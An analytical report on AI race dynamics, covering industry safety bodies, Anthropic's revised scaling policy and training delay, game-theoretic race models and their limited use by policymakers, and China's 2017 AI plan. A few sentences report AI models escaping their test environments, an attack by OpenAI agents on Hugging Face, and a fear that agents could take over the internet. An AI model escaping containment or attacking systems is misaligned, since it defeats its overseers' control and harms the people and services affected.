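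Supporters of these bodies can argue that even limited cooperation is a start toward trust. Askell and colleagues recommended that rivals become more open in small steps, and the Frontier Model Forum has done roughly that, moving from publishing reports to exchanging confidential warnings. Companies that later wanted to verify a slowdown would already have secure channels, lawyers who knew the rules and some shared definitions. So far, though, members have mostly shared information they could disclose at little risk to themselves. There is no public sign that either the Partnership or the Forum has disciplined a member or led one to delay a model.

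Critics suspect that the bodies protect their members and help them avoid stricter laws. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, cites a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that such organisations solve the problem. The person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations. Some in the industry fear that the new authority would shut out smaller competitors, especially developers of open-source models.

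On the same account, it is hard to accuse every company of avoiding regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg and Huang then signed the accord, which imposed no legal requirements. Meta and Nvidia may well have found it an attractive substitute for regulation. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility".

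A large company can afford rules that would ruin a small one, so wanting regulation doesn't prove good intentions. A better test is how much the new authority would burden its founders. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be exempt from the first round of evaluations, so at first the testing would fall mainly on the three companies that proposed it. But the authority would also decide how capable a model must be before its developer has to submit to testing, and the companies have not yet settled who could join and vote on that threshold.

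## Whether competition has made developers cut safety

Joint pledges leave most safety decisions to each company, and the race models assume that a company with close rivals will be less careful than it would be alone. Anthropic gave almost exactly that reason for withdrawing a promise, but it has also slowed down without waiting for anyone else.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to look for dangers in new models from months to days. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Both explanations may be true, and the length of a test is a poor guide to its quality. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic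 (2026) maintains that the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests. An outsider can't tell whether the company made the change to reduce its own burden or to fix a bad rule.

Accidents are just as hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models, including Google's, escaped their test environments, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The companies' containment was too weak, but it might have been too weak even without competition.

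Safety policies are better evidence, because companies have made them depend partly on what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

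Anthropic's clause was originally narrower. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Conditionally safe developers in the evolutionary models behave similarly. No public record shows that either company has used its clause.

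### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they didn't. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company dropped the promise. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise because of what its rivals might do.

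The new commitments depend on the position of those rivals. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
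| Every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor is close and may be careless | No promise to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic would wait only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leader in the 2013 model behaves in much the same way when capabilities are public, because its lead limits how much safety it can choose. The last situation is the most dangerous in the models. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing there too, but a rival can't rely on it to pause.

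The second promise requires strong evidence about *every* close competitor, which becomes harder to get as their number grows. If Anthropic were 90% sure of each of four rivals, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 66% sure of all four. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and lower them if rivals were lax, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. When Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, it therefore now defaults to the weaker safeguards.

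Anthropic's policy comes unusually close to measuring how much competition reduces safety, because it lists what the company will do regardless of what others do beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious research into that level of security, keep detailed records of its own AI development, and publish risk reports.

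Competition explains only part of this difference. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the rewrite when it announced the new policy. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. The think tank RAND had also judged the highest standard of security "currently not possible" for anyone, so a company with no rivals would have struggled to meet it too.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it kept all its protections. The old promise gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep, which seems right as far as honesty goes. But a pause would have attracted attention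 that a published report on unacceptable risk will not, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Other critics were harsher. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't all object for the same reason. The statement is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but it can't show what the company would have done with less competition.

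### Slowing down without the others

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. By September Amodei wanted to slow down anyway, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was his fear that more capable agents would repeat the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He thought such agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

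He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify but don't slow development themselves, so the company offered the part of the plan that would put it at the least disadvantage against its rivals, as the models would predict. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. Their approval did not require them to give anything up. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng,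 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement between major laboratories while other forces still pushed for acceleration.

In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the delay. A passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

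Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is far below six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The two claims also concern different things, since six weeks might matter a good deal to Anthropic's market position and still hardly change when the world gets dangerous AI.

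Some of the company's other measures may matter more. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and it limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one.

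Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Lifland gives these median estimates of how far each rule would push back two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

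Both rows assume that developers apply the rule to the end, but Anthropic has promised only a trial. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait between a sixth and a quarter as long as its chief executive thinks everyone should. This supports the models' premise about as directly as a company's own words can, although it is uncertain whether Anthropic would accept a legal requirement to wait 90 days.

Outsiders also have trouble telling a deliberate delay from an ordinary gap between projects. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so brazen that an employee would expose it. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic and could say publicly whether the pause was real if the company let them.

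### Whether safety sells

Amodei's case for staying in the race is that companies can also compete to be more responsible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

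This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei is the only source for it and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will get them hired. The other companies would then be responding to a false signal.

Safety policies are a better test because anyone can read them. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks. This is a success for the upward race. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and the companies that adopted Anthropic's promises can easily follow its retreat from them.

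Anthropic's rule for matching competitors' safeguards suggests a limit to how much competition can improve safety. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, provided it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Competition of this kind can spread inexpensive improvements through an industry, but it is much less likely to spread long delays, which the race models are mainly about.

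Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the training delay, which at first seemed to support the idea that safety sells. But one morning's trading is thin evidence, particularly for a company that had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier. Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If the AI Futures Project is right, the delay cost very little, so the rise doesn't show how investors would react to a year-long pause. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted in February that the company struggled to balance safety with profits, which would be odd if safety reliably paid for itself.

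Amodei accepts that a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but also that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a "race to the top" on safety. Since Amodei concedes that a company can also raise safety standards without leading, Mowshowitz sees little reason to race to superintelligence. The objection is strong against a company that advances the frontier, but weaker if several others would have reached the same point a few weeks later.

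Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but doubts his motive because Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it and all the proposals benefit Anthropic. He also argues that evaluators based in a company's offices without government power behind them will end up working for the company. A slowdown could be a good idea even if it serves the leading company's interests, but support from companies that are behind would be better evidence that the industry wants one.

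### Which game the companies are playing

Nobody can observe how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would have behaved without rivals. A laboratory with no rivals might test its models for longer, or it might grow careless because customers had nowhere else to go. Companies also choose what to disclose. They announce delays in essays by their chief executives, while news of a shortened test usually comes from staff who talk to reporters, so counting the known cases on each side would measure publicity as much as conduct. A company could also blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

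Anthropic's written commitments fit the assurance game, since it promises to be careful if its competitors are and does not claim the right to rush past a careful rival. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have a reason to make that promise, because it gains whenever its rival slows down. The November delay doesn't show which game Anthropic is playing, since a company in either one might accept a small setback for the sake of its reputation.

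A commenter on StanislavKrym's post shows how the assurance game could still end in a race. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. It would then expect a worse outcome from stopping alone than from racing, although stopping together might be better than either. If every company believes it is the responsible one, they will all race for the same reason.

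The companies may have different payoffs. One company determined to race is enough to make a rival race too, even if the rival would rather hold back, just as with two states that disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Meta's opposition to federal oversight makes it hard to assume that no company is determined to race.

The waiting period could eventually provide better evidence. If OpenAI and Google adopted a verified 60-day wait and no law required one, a company with a 14-day wait would lengthen it to match in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep the shorter wait to gain a lead.

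## Why policymakers made little use of the models

Official documents on AI and security often describe a race but seem to make little use of the race models. The publication record does not support a common explanation for this, that researchers lost interest in such models after the first few years.

### What researchers published

Preprint archives and the reference lists of recent papers turn up at least 27 works that set out an AI race as a formal game:

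| Period | Papers | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2019–2022 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 2023–2024 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2025–2026 | 15 | 7.5 |

The count includes simple payoff tables and experiments based on earlier games. Without those and the papers that model the race only in passing, the numbers are 1, 7, 3 and 11, which is much the same pattern. The list is surely incomplete, and older papers are harder to find, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. But there is no sign of a fall, and 12 of the 27 papers date from 2026.

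The models' share of attention fell. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at AI conferences, counted 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The 27 race papers include two from 2020 and three from 2025, so the number of safety papers per race paper rose from 17 to more than 400. This ratio gives only a sense of scale, because race models mostly appear outside these conferences.

Citations are modest too. As of May 2026, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, listed 85 citations of the 2016 version of the first model, or eight to nine a year. That is an undercount, because Crossref misses many preprints and think-tank reports, where much of this work appears.

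The newer economic models also draw on only part of the older literature. Neither *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* nor Fudenberg and Koh's September paper mentions the evolutionary models in its review of earlier work on AI races, although more than half of the papers from 2019 to 2022 use such models. An official would have had trouble finding an agreed body of results.

### What officials cited

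The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress, had at least one chance to consider the first model. In September 2020 three organisations that work on AI risk, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, sent it *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. The document recommends that the Defense Department reward safety over speed and that the United States open talks with its rivals. Although the three organisations took the model seriously, they cited the 2013 report in a footnote to support a single sentence, which raises the general worry that deploying AI prematurely could compromise safety. They didn't use the model's findings about enmity, information or the number of teams.

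The NSCAI published its final report in 2021. None of the 32 endnotes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the chapter most concerned with arms control, cites a race model. One of the other 15 chapters might, but such a model would have been most useful in the chapter on weapons.

The commission did borrow the vocabulary of game theory. It proposed that the United States, Russia and China each promise that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and called this a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". It reasoned that countries would have less incentive to build risky command systems if they were confident that others weren't building them. But that describes an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would still have just as much incentive to build the systems, however confident it was that the others weren't. The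 proposal may well be sensible, but only if the countries are in an assurance game.

In the same chapter, the commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify compliance. The two positions are compatible if a country gains little advantage over a restrained rival by automating nuclear launch but a large one by using autonomous weapons. A payoff table would have made that assumption explicit.

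The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the words "Winning the Race" above its title and opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its first two notes cite an executive order and a speech by Vice President JD Vance, neither of which analyses how a rival might respond.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has many authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory, so unfamiliarity with the field is unlikely to have been an obstacle. The author list doesn't show, however, whether anyone applied this expertise to races.

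Analysts close to government have begun to build race models themselves. At RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) wrote *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* for policymakers. A second RAND model, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, followed in June 2026. But no agency commissioned the 2025 model. RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its income and from gifts, many of them from philanthropic funders. The 2025 model therefore shows that analysts want officials to use race models, not that officials asked for them.

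### Missing numbers and results that reverse

No official seems to have explained publicly why they set the race models aside. Many of the obstacles to using them are well documented, but any claim that a particular obstacle deterred officials is conjecture.

One documented obstacle is that nobody has measured some of the models' inputs, such as enmity. Han and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that there was not yet enough data on an AI race, and gave this as a reason to build a model. That is a sensible way to do research, but it leaves officials without numbers to put into the model. The lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because officials often rely on arguments about deterrence, which also depend on things nobody has measured, such as how a rival would respond to a threat.

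The models' results can also reverse when an assumption changes, as Abraham and colleagues' model illustrates. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than half. Whenever either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

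(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if *c* is larger. The left side is what a country gains, before counting the danger, by accelerating while its rival doesn't.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. The left side is then 20, and each country's payoffs are:

| | *c* = 15 | *c* = 25 | *c* = 25, doubled if both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a normal pace | 60 | 60 | 60 |
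| Accelerate while the rival doesn't | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| Both accelerate | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Keep a normal pace while the rival accelerates | 25 | 15 | 15 |

At a cost of 15, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. At 25, a country should keep a normal pace if it trusts its rival to do the same. The last column assumes that two reckless projects are twice as dangerous as one. A normal pace is then better whatever the rival does, so there is no race. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the extensions that could alter their results. An official choosing between sanctions, inspections and doing nothing would have to know which column was right.

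The outcome also depends on timing. If the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, benefits from caution along the way can sustain cooperation even in the first column's case. In that version, those benefits must be worth more than 1.25 per round if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, but more than 20 if the chance is 80%. By contrast, in Root's model, published by the same organisation, repeated play makes competition worse.

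Some models' assumptions determine their conclusions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out safety, so anything that slows a country's own development counts as a loss, and a prisoner's dilemma follows. Katzke and Futerman instead assume that governments want above all to survive, and they find an assurance game. Officials who already favour a race or a treaty can therefore find a model that supports their position.

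Reversals can still be useful because they show which fact matters most. In the RAND model, that fact is whether the added danger outweighs the gain from accelerating alone. An official could ask intelligence analysts or AI researchers about it without accepting any particular number.

### Whether the models offer anything to do

Some papers do examine policy instruments, so another complaint, that the models name none an official could use, is partly wrong. Han and colleagues compared sanctions with rewards, then Bova and colleagues analysed the windfall clause in 2021, and Jensen and colleagues studied the price of computing power in 2023. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a matchmaker to arrange deals between developers, on the grounds that cooperating directly is not currently in their interest.

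A fairer complaint is that officials can seldom use the models to decide how to set a particular policy. Jensen and colleagues' model, for instance, does not settle whether a tax on AI chips would make a race safer. The windfall clause is a pledge for companies to sign, so it gives governments little to do.

Other models leave out the choice an official would ask about. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every country learns about safety at the same fixed rate, so waiting longer is the only way to make AGI safer. That model can't be used to estimate what a larger budget for safety research would achieve, though the paper sketches an extension that could.

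### The turn to regulating models

Between 2021 and 2023, many AI governance researchers turned to measures that governments could write into law, such as licences for developers, tests for dangerous capabilities and controls on computing power. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, describes how the wider debate changed. For most of the preceding decade, Western discussion had centred on ethical principles and voluntary codes, and in 2021 two legal scholars predicted that this "soft law" would stay dominant for the foreseeable future. Then the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made regulation seem urgent. Hadfield's own work moved in the same direction, from the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, which she wrote with Askell and Brundage, to regulation.

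Many of the new proposals set a threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, above which special rules apply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites examples from the European Union and California. Regulators can check whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, which is far more practical than estimating enmity. The same paper argues that the frontier moves so fast that thresholds soon go out of date, and proposes regulating companies instead. Race models might be more useful for that, because most of them describe companies' choices.

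The change in priorities is documented, but the idea that it pushed the race models aside is conjecture. Researchers produced about as many of these models per year in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The new proposals also address the problem of racing. A licence that a reckless company could lose changes its payoffs, and outside tests help rivals see whether it is being careful. Some researchers may have thought they understood racing well enough and moved on to remedies.

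The Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the first race model, closed in April 2024. That was three years after the NSCAI's report, so the closure can't explain why the commission made so little use of the models. Researchers elsewhere, including economists at MIT, Columbia and Texas A&M, produced new models after it closed.

### A different question

Security officials tend to ask how their country can stay ahead or avoid a war, while the race models are about how careful the rivals will be. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) recommends one overview of AI and international relations, an article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz whose title includes "the Balance of Power". Delay usually makes the technology safer in a race model, but the commission treated it as a danger in itself, warning that slow adoption would leave future Americans with outdated tools against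 modern adversaries.

The commission recognised that haste could be dangerous too, and advised the government to follow the basketball coach John Wooden's maxim, "be quick, but don't hurry." The 2013 model concerns the same trade-off, but it also covers the case where a rival is willing to hurry, which the maxim doesn't help with.

This difference in outlook is the best-supported explanation because it shows in what officials read and wrote. NSCAI had outside advice, and described hundreds of discussions with strategists, technologists, ethicists, diplomats, academics and others. The outlook has also persisted. In 2025 RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned papers from experts in AI, international relations and national security. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents the subject mainly as one of international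 stability.

Some researchers were cautious for a different reason. They feared that talk of a race could help start one. Han and colleagues noted in 2019 that AI experts were asking people to communicate carefully about the subject. Rendall and colleagues had the same concern in 2026, and judged that only Washington appeared to be spreading the story of a race to superintelligence. The fear is well documented, but there is no good evidence that it kept the models from officials, and researchers continued to publish papers with "race" in the title.

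### What was different about nuclear weapons

Game theory did reach officials during the Cold War. According to *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a RAND newsletter about its new model, RAND researchers developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s. The US Air Force paid for most of RAND's early work. In the 1960s the US government's arms control agency also hired game theorists, including Robert Aumann, to study negotiations in which each side hides information. The theorists thus worked for government clients that had decisions to make, whereas RAND had to find readers for its 2025 model after building it.

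The US government was the customer for models of the nuclear arms race, and it also controlled the weapons. The president could decide how many missiles to build and where to put them, so a model with two governments as its players described the choice fairly well. Companies, however, develop most frontier AI, and a government can influence their pace only through laws, contracts or export controls.

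The United States and the Soviet Union also knew what a nuclear explosion would do. But nobody has seen an AGI catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation between the United States and China depends on a shared view that the danger of AGI outweighs the benefit of winning the race.

Nuclear arms were easier to verify as well. Satellites could count missile silos, but the NSCAI thought that proving whether a weapon was autonomous would require giving foreign inspectors access to its code at short notice. Nuclear safety technology was also easier to share. According to the commission, in the 1970s the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. These locks make a weapon safer but not more powerful. The commission was unsure whether AI had any equivalent,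 and in several race models extra safety does affect performance or speed.

The comparison can easily overstate the nuclear theorists' influence. Historians disagree about how much formal game theory shaped nuclear decisions, as opposed to engineering studies and political judgement. Ideas such as the credible threat probably spread much more widely than the equations did.

### Influence without citations

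A simple model can change how people think even if they never read it, and the models of the AGI race may have done so. Few officials would cite a mathematical paper in a strategy document, so counting citations may underestimate the models' influence.

There are some traces of the models, such as the NSCAI's mention of a prisoner's dilemma, although the label was wrong. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, identifies that game's structure in the popular argument that if "we" don't build AGI, "they" will, which would be worse. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it resembles the first model more closely, because Armstrong and colleagues had recommended that rivals merge their projects.

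The models could plausibly have influenced companies through the people who worked on them. Amanda Askell, for instance, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic after co-writing the 2019 paper on cooperation. But executives could have reached the same conclusions without any model, since business people worried about being undercut by careless competitors long before game theory existed. A shared phrase is weak evidence of influence, and a policy based on one of the less obvious results, such as the finding that knowing more about a rival can increase the danger, would be much stronger evidence.

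Public debate has also influenced the models. Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper on when companies would slow down voluntarily opens with Amodei's call to slow down and an open letter signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

If race models did shape public argument, the part that spread best was the bleakest, the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* identifies it as a central assumption of the case for racing and disputes it. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma implies that restraint is foolish whatever the other side does. In the RAND model, that is true only if the gain from accelerating alone is larger than the added danger, and people can repeat the term without saying why they think it is.

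## China's 2017 AI plan and Putin's remark on AI leadership

Accounts of an AI race between states usually begin with two events from 2017. In July, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and on 1 September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Americans who worried about a race quoted both, often leaving out the parts that complicate the idea of a race.

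### What China planned

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan came from the State Council, China's cabinet, on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of four specialists, gives three stages:

| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
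| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Reach world-leading levels overall and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the time. Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, compared the targets with a market research firm's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. On that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) adds that the line between the core industry and the rest is unclear. Ding treated general-purpose research, software and chips as the core, and products such as smart cars and robots as the rest.

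Under the plan, China would lead by selling more AI, making more discoveries, training more experts and using the technology more widely, from hospitals to fisheries. Only one country can be the primary centre of innovation, but the contest has no end point at which the winner takes everything. The plan does not set AGI as a goal. It comes closest in a passage on systems that combine people and machines, which says their learning should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

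The plan treats AI as a contest between states. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims for a "first-mover advantage". Civilian researchers and the armed forces would exchange AI technology, which the military would use for command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. At home, AI would help maintain "social stability" by detecting changes in what groups of people think and feel. But the plan doesn't name the United States as a rival, and it admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

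The plan also gives safety more space than most retellings suggest. It calls for China to have its first ethical norms for AI in some areas by 2020, and its first AI laws and ways of assessing AI security by 2025. Developers would be accountable for their designs, and regulators would supervise AI from the design of an algorithm to its use. The plan also promises international cooperation on shared problems, including "robot alienation and safety supervision". A rival could take this as a sign that China was willing to talk, but the plan includes no offer to slow AI development or let anyone inspect Chinese projects.

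### How far the plan bound anyone

In the notice that opens *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council told every ministry and provincial government to "carefully implement" the plan. The plan created an office in the science ministry to oversee the work, with annual assessments. When the office opened four months later, 15 agencies were involved, according to Ding. In December the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* reproduces. Ding saw signs of a struggle over who would control AI policy, because an earlier plan had shared the task among four agencies and the State Council's plan put the science ministry in charge.

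Officials were ordered to act but had much freedom to choose what to do. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) describes the plan as a "wish list". In English, its headline goals take up 530 words, while its list of desired technologies takes up 6,704. Local officials could improve their chances of promotion by delivering something on the list. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture capital fund for AI, and a Beijing police district spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. MacroPolo expected a good deal of waste and corruption, and thought the approach was better suited to building an industry than to producing scientific breakthroughs.

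Ding identified four misconceptions about China's AI effort: that the State Council's plan had started it, that Beijing directed all of it, that China was winning, and that nobody there discussed AI safety. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily well before the government set targets. On Ding's index of AI capability, which he called a first estimate and based on a few rough indicators, China scored 17 and the United States 33. On safety, he cited a book in which Tencent's research institute called for "strong regulations", though other leaders of Chinese AI dismissed the idea.

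The translators reached similar conclusions within two weeks of the plan's release. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus because it said little about how China would achieve its aims except by spending money. He thought the plan was not merely a ploy for world domination, because its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. He also warned against dismissing it, since the government would put real money and political effort behind it. Elsa Kania, another translator, put more weight on the military passages and thought China might overtake the United States.

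American plans may have influenced the Chinese one. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, and the next September two American analysts published an article titled *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (Foreign Policy, 2017). Ding agrees that the Chinese drafters probably knew the reports, and quotes Chinese scholars who wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in issuing a national strategy. American influence therefore seems likely, but it is hard to tell how much it shaped the plan, because China's 2006 science plan had already set up large national projects of the same kind. Ding also cautions that Americans may wrongly assume others react to events as Americans would.

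### What Putin told the schoolchildren

Putin made his remark in Yaroslavl on the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised "open lesson" that more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch. The lesson was mainly about careers and the country's future. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains his opening remarks, which don't mention AI. He told the children that Russia faced fierce competition from countries with larger populations or better technology, but that he meant competitors, not enemies.

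Later in the event, he turned to AI, warning of threats that were hard to predict and saying that whoever led in the field would "become the ruler of the world". AP's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017) reports that he thought it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. If Russia came to lead, he added, it would share the technology with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. According to The Moscow Times, he also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a country whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. He said Russia had to start work at once to avoid ending up at the back of the line.

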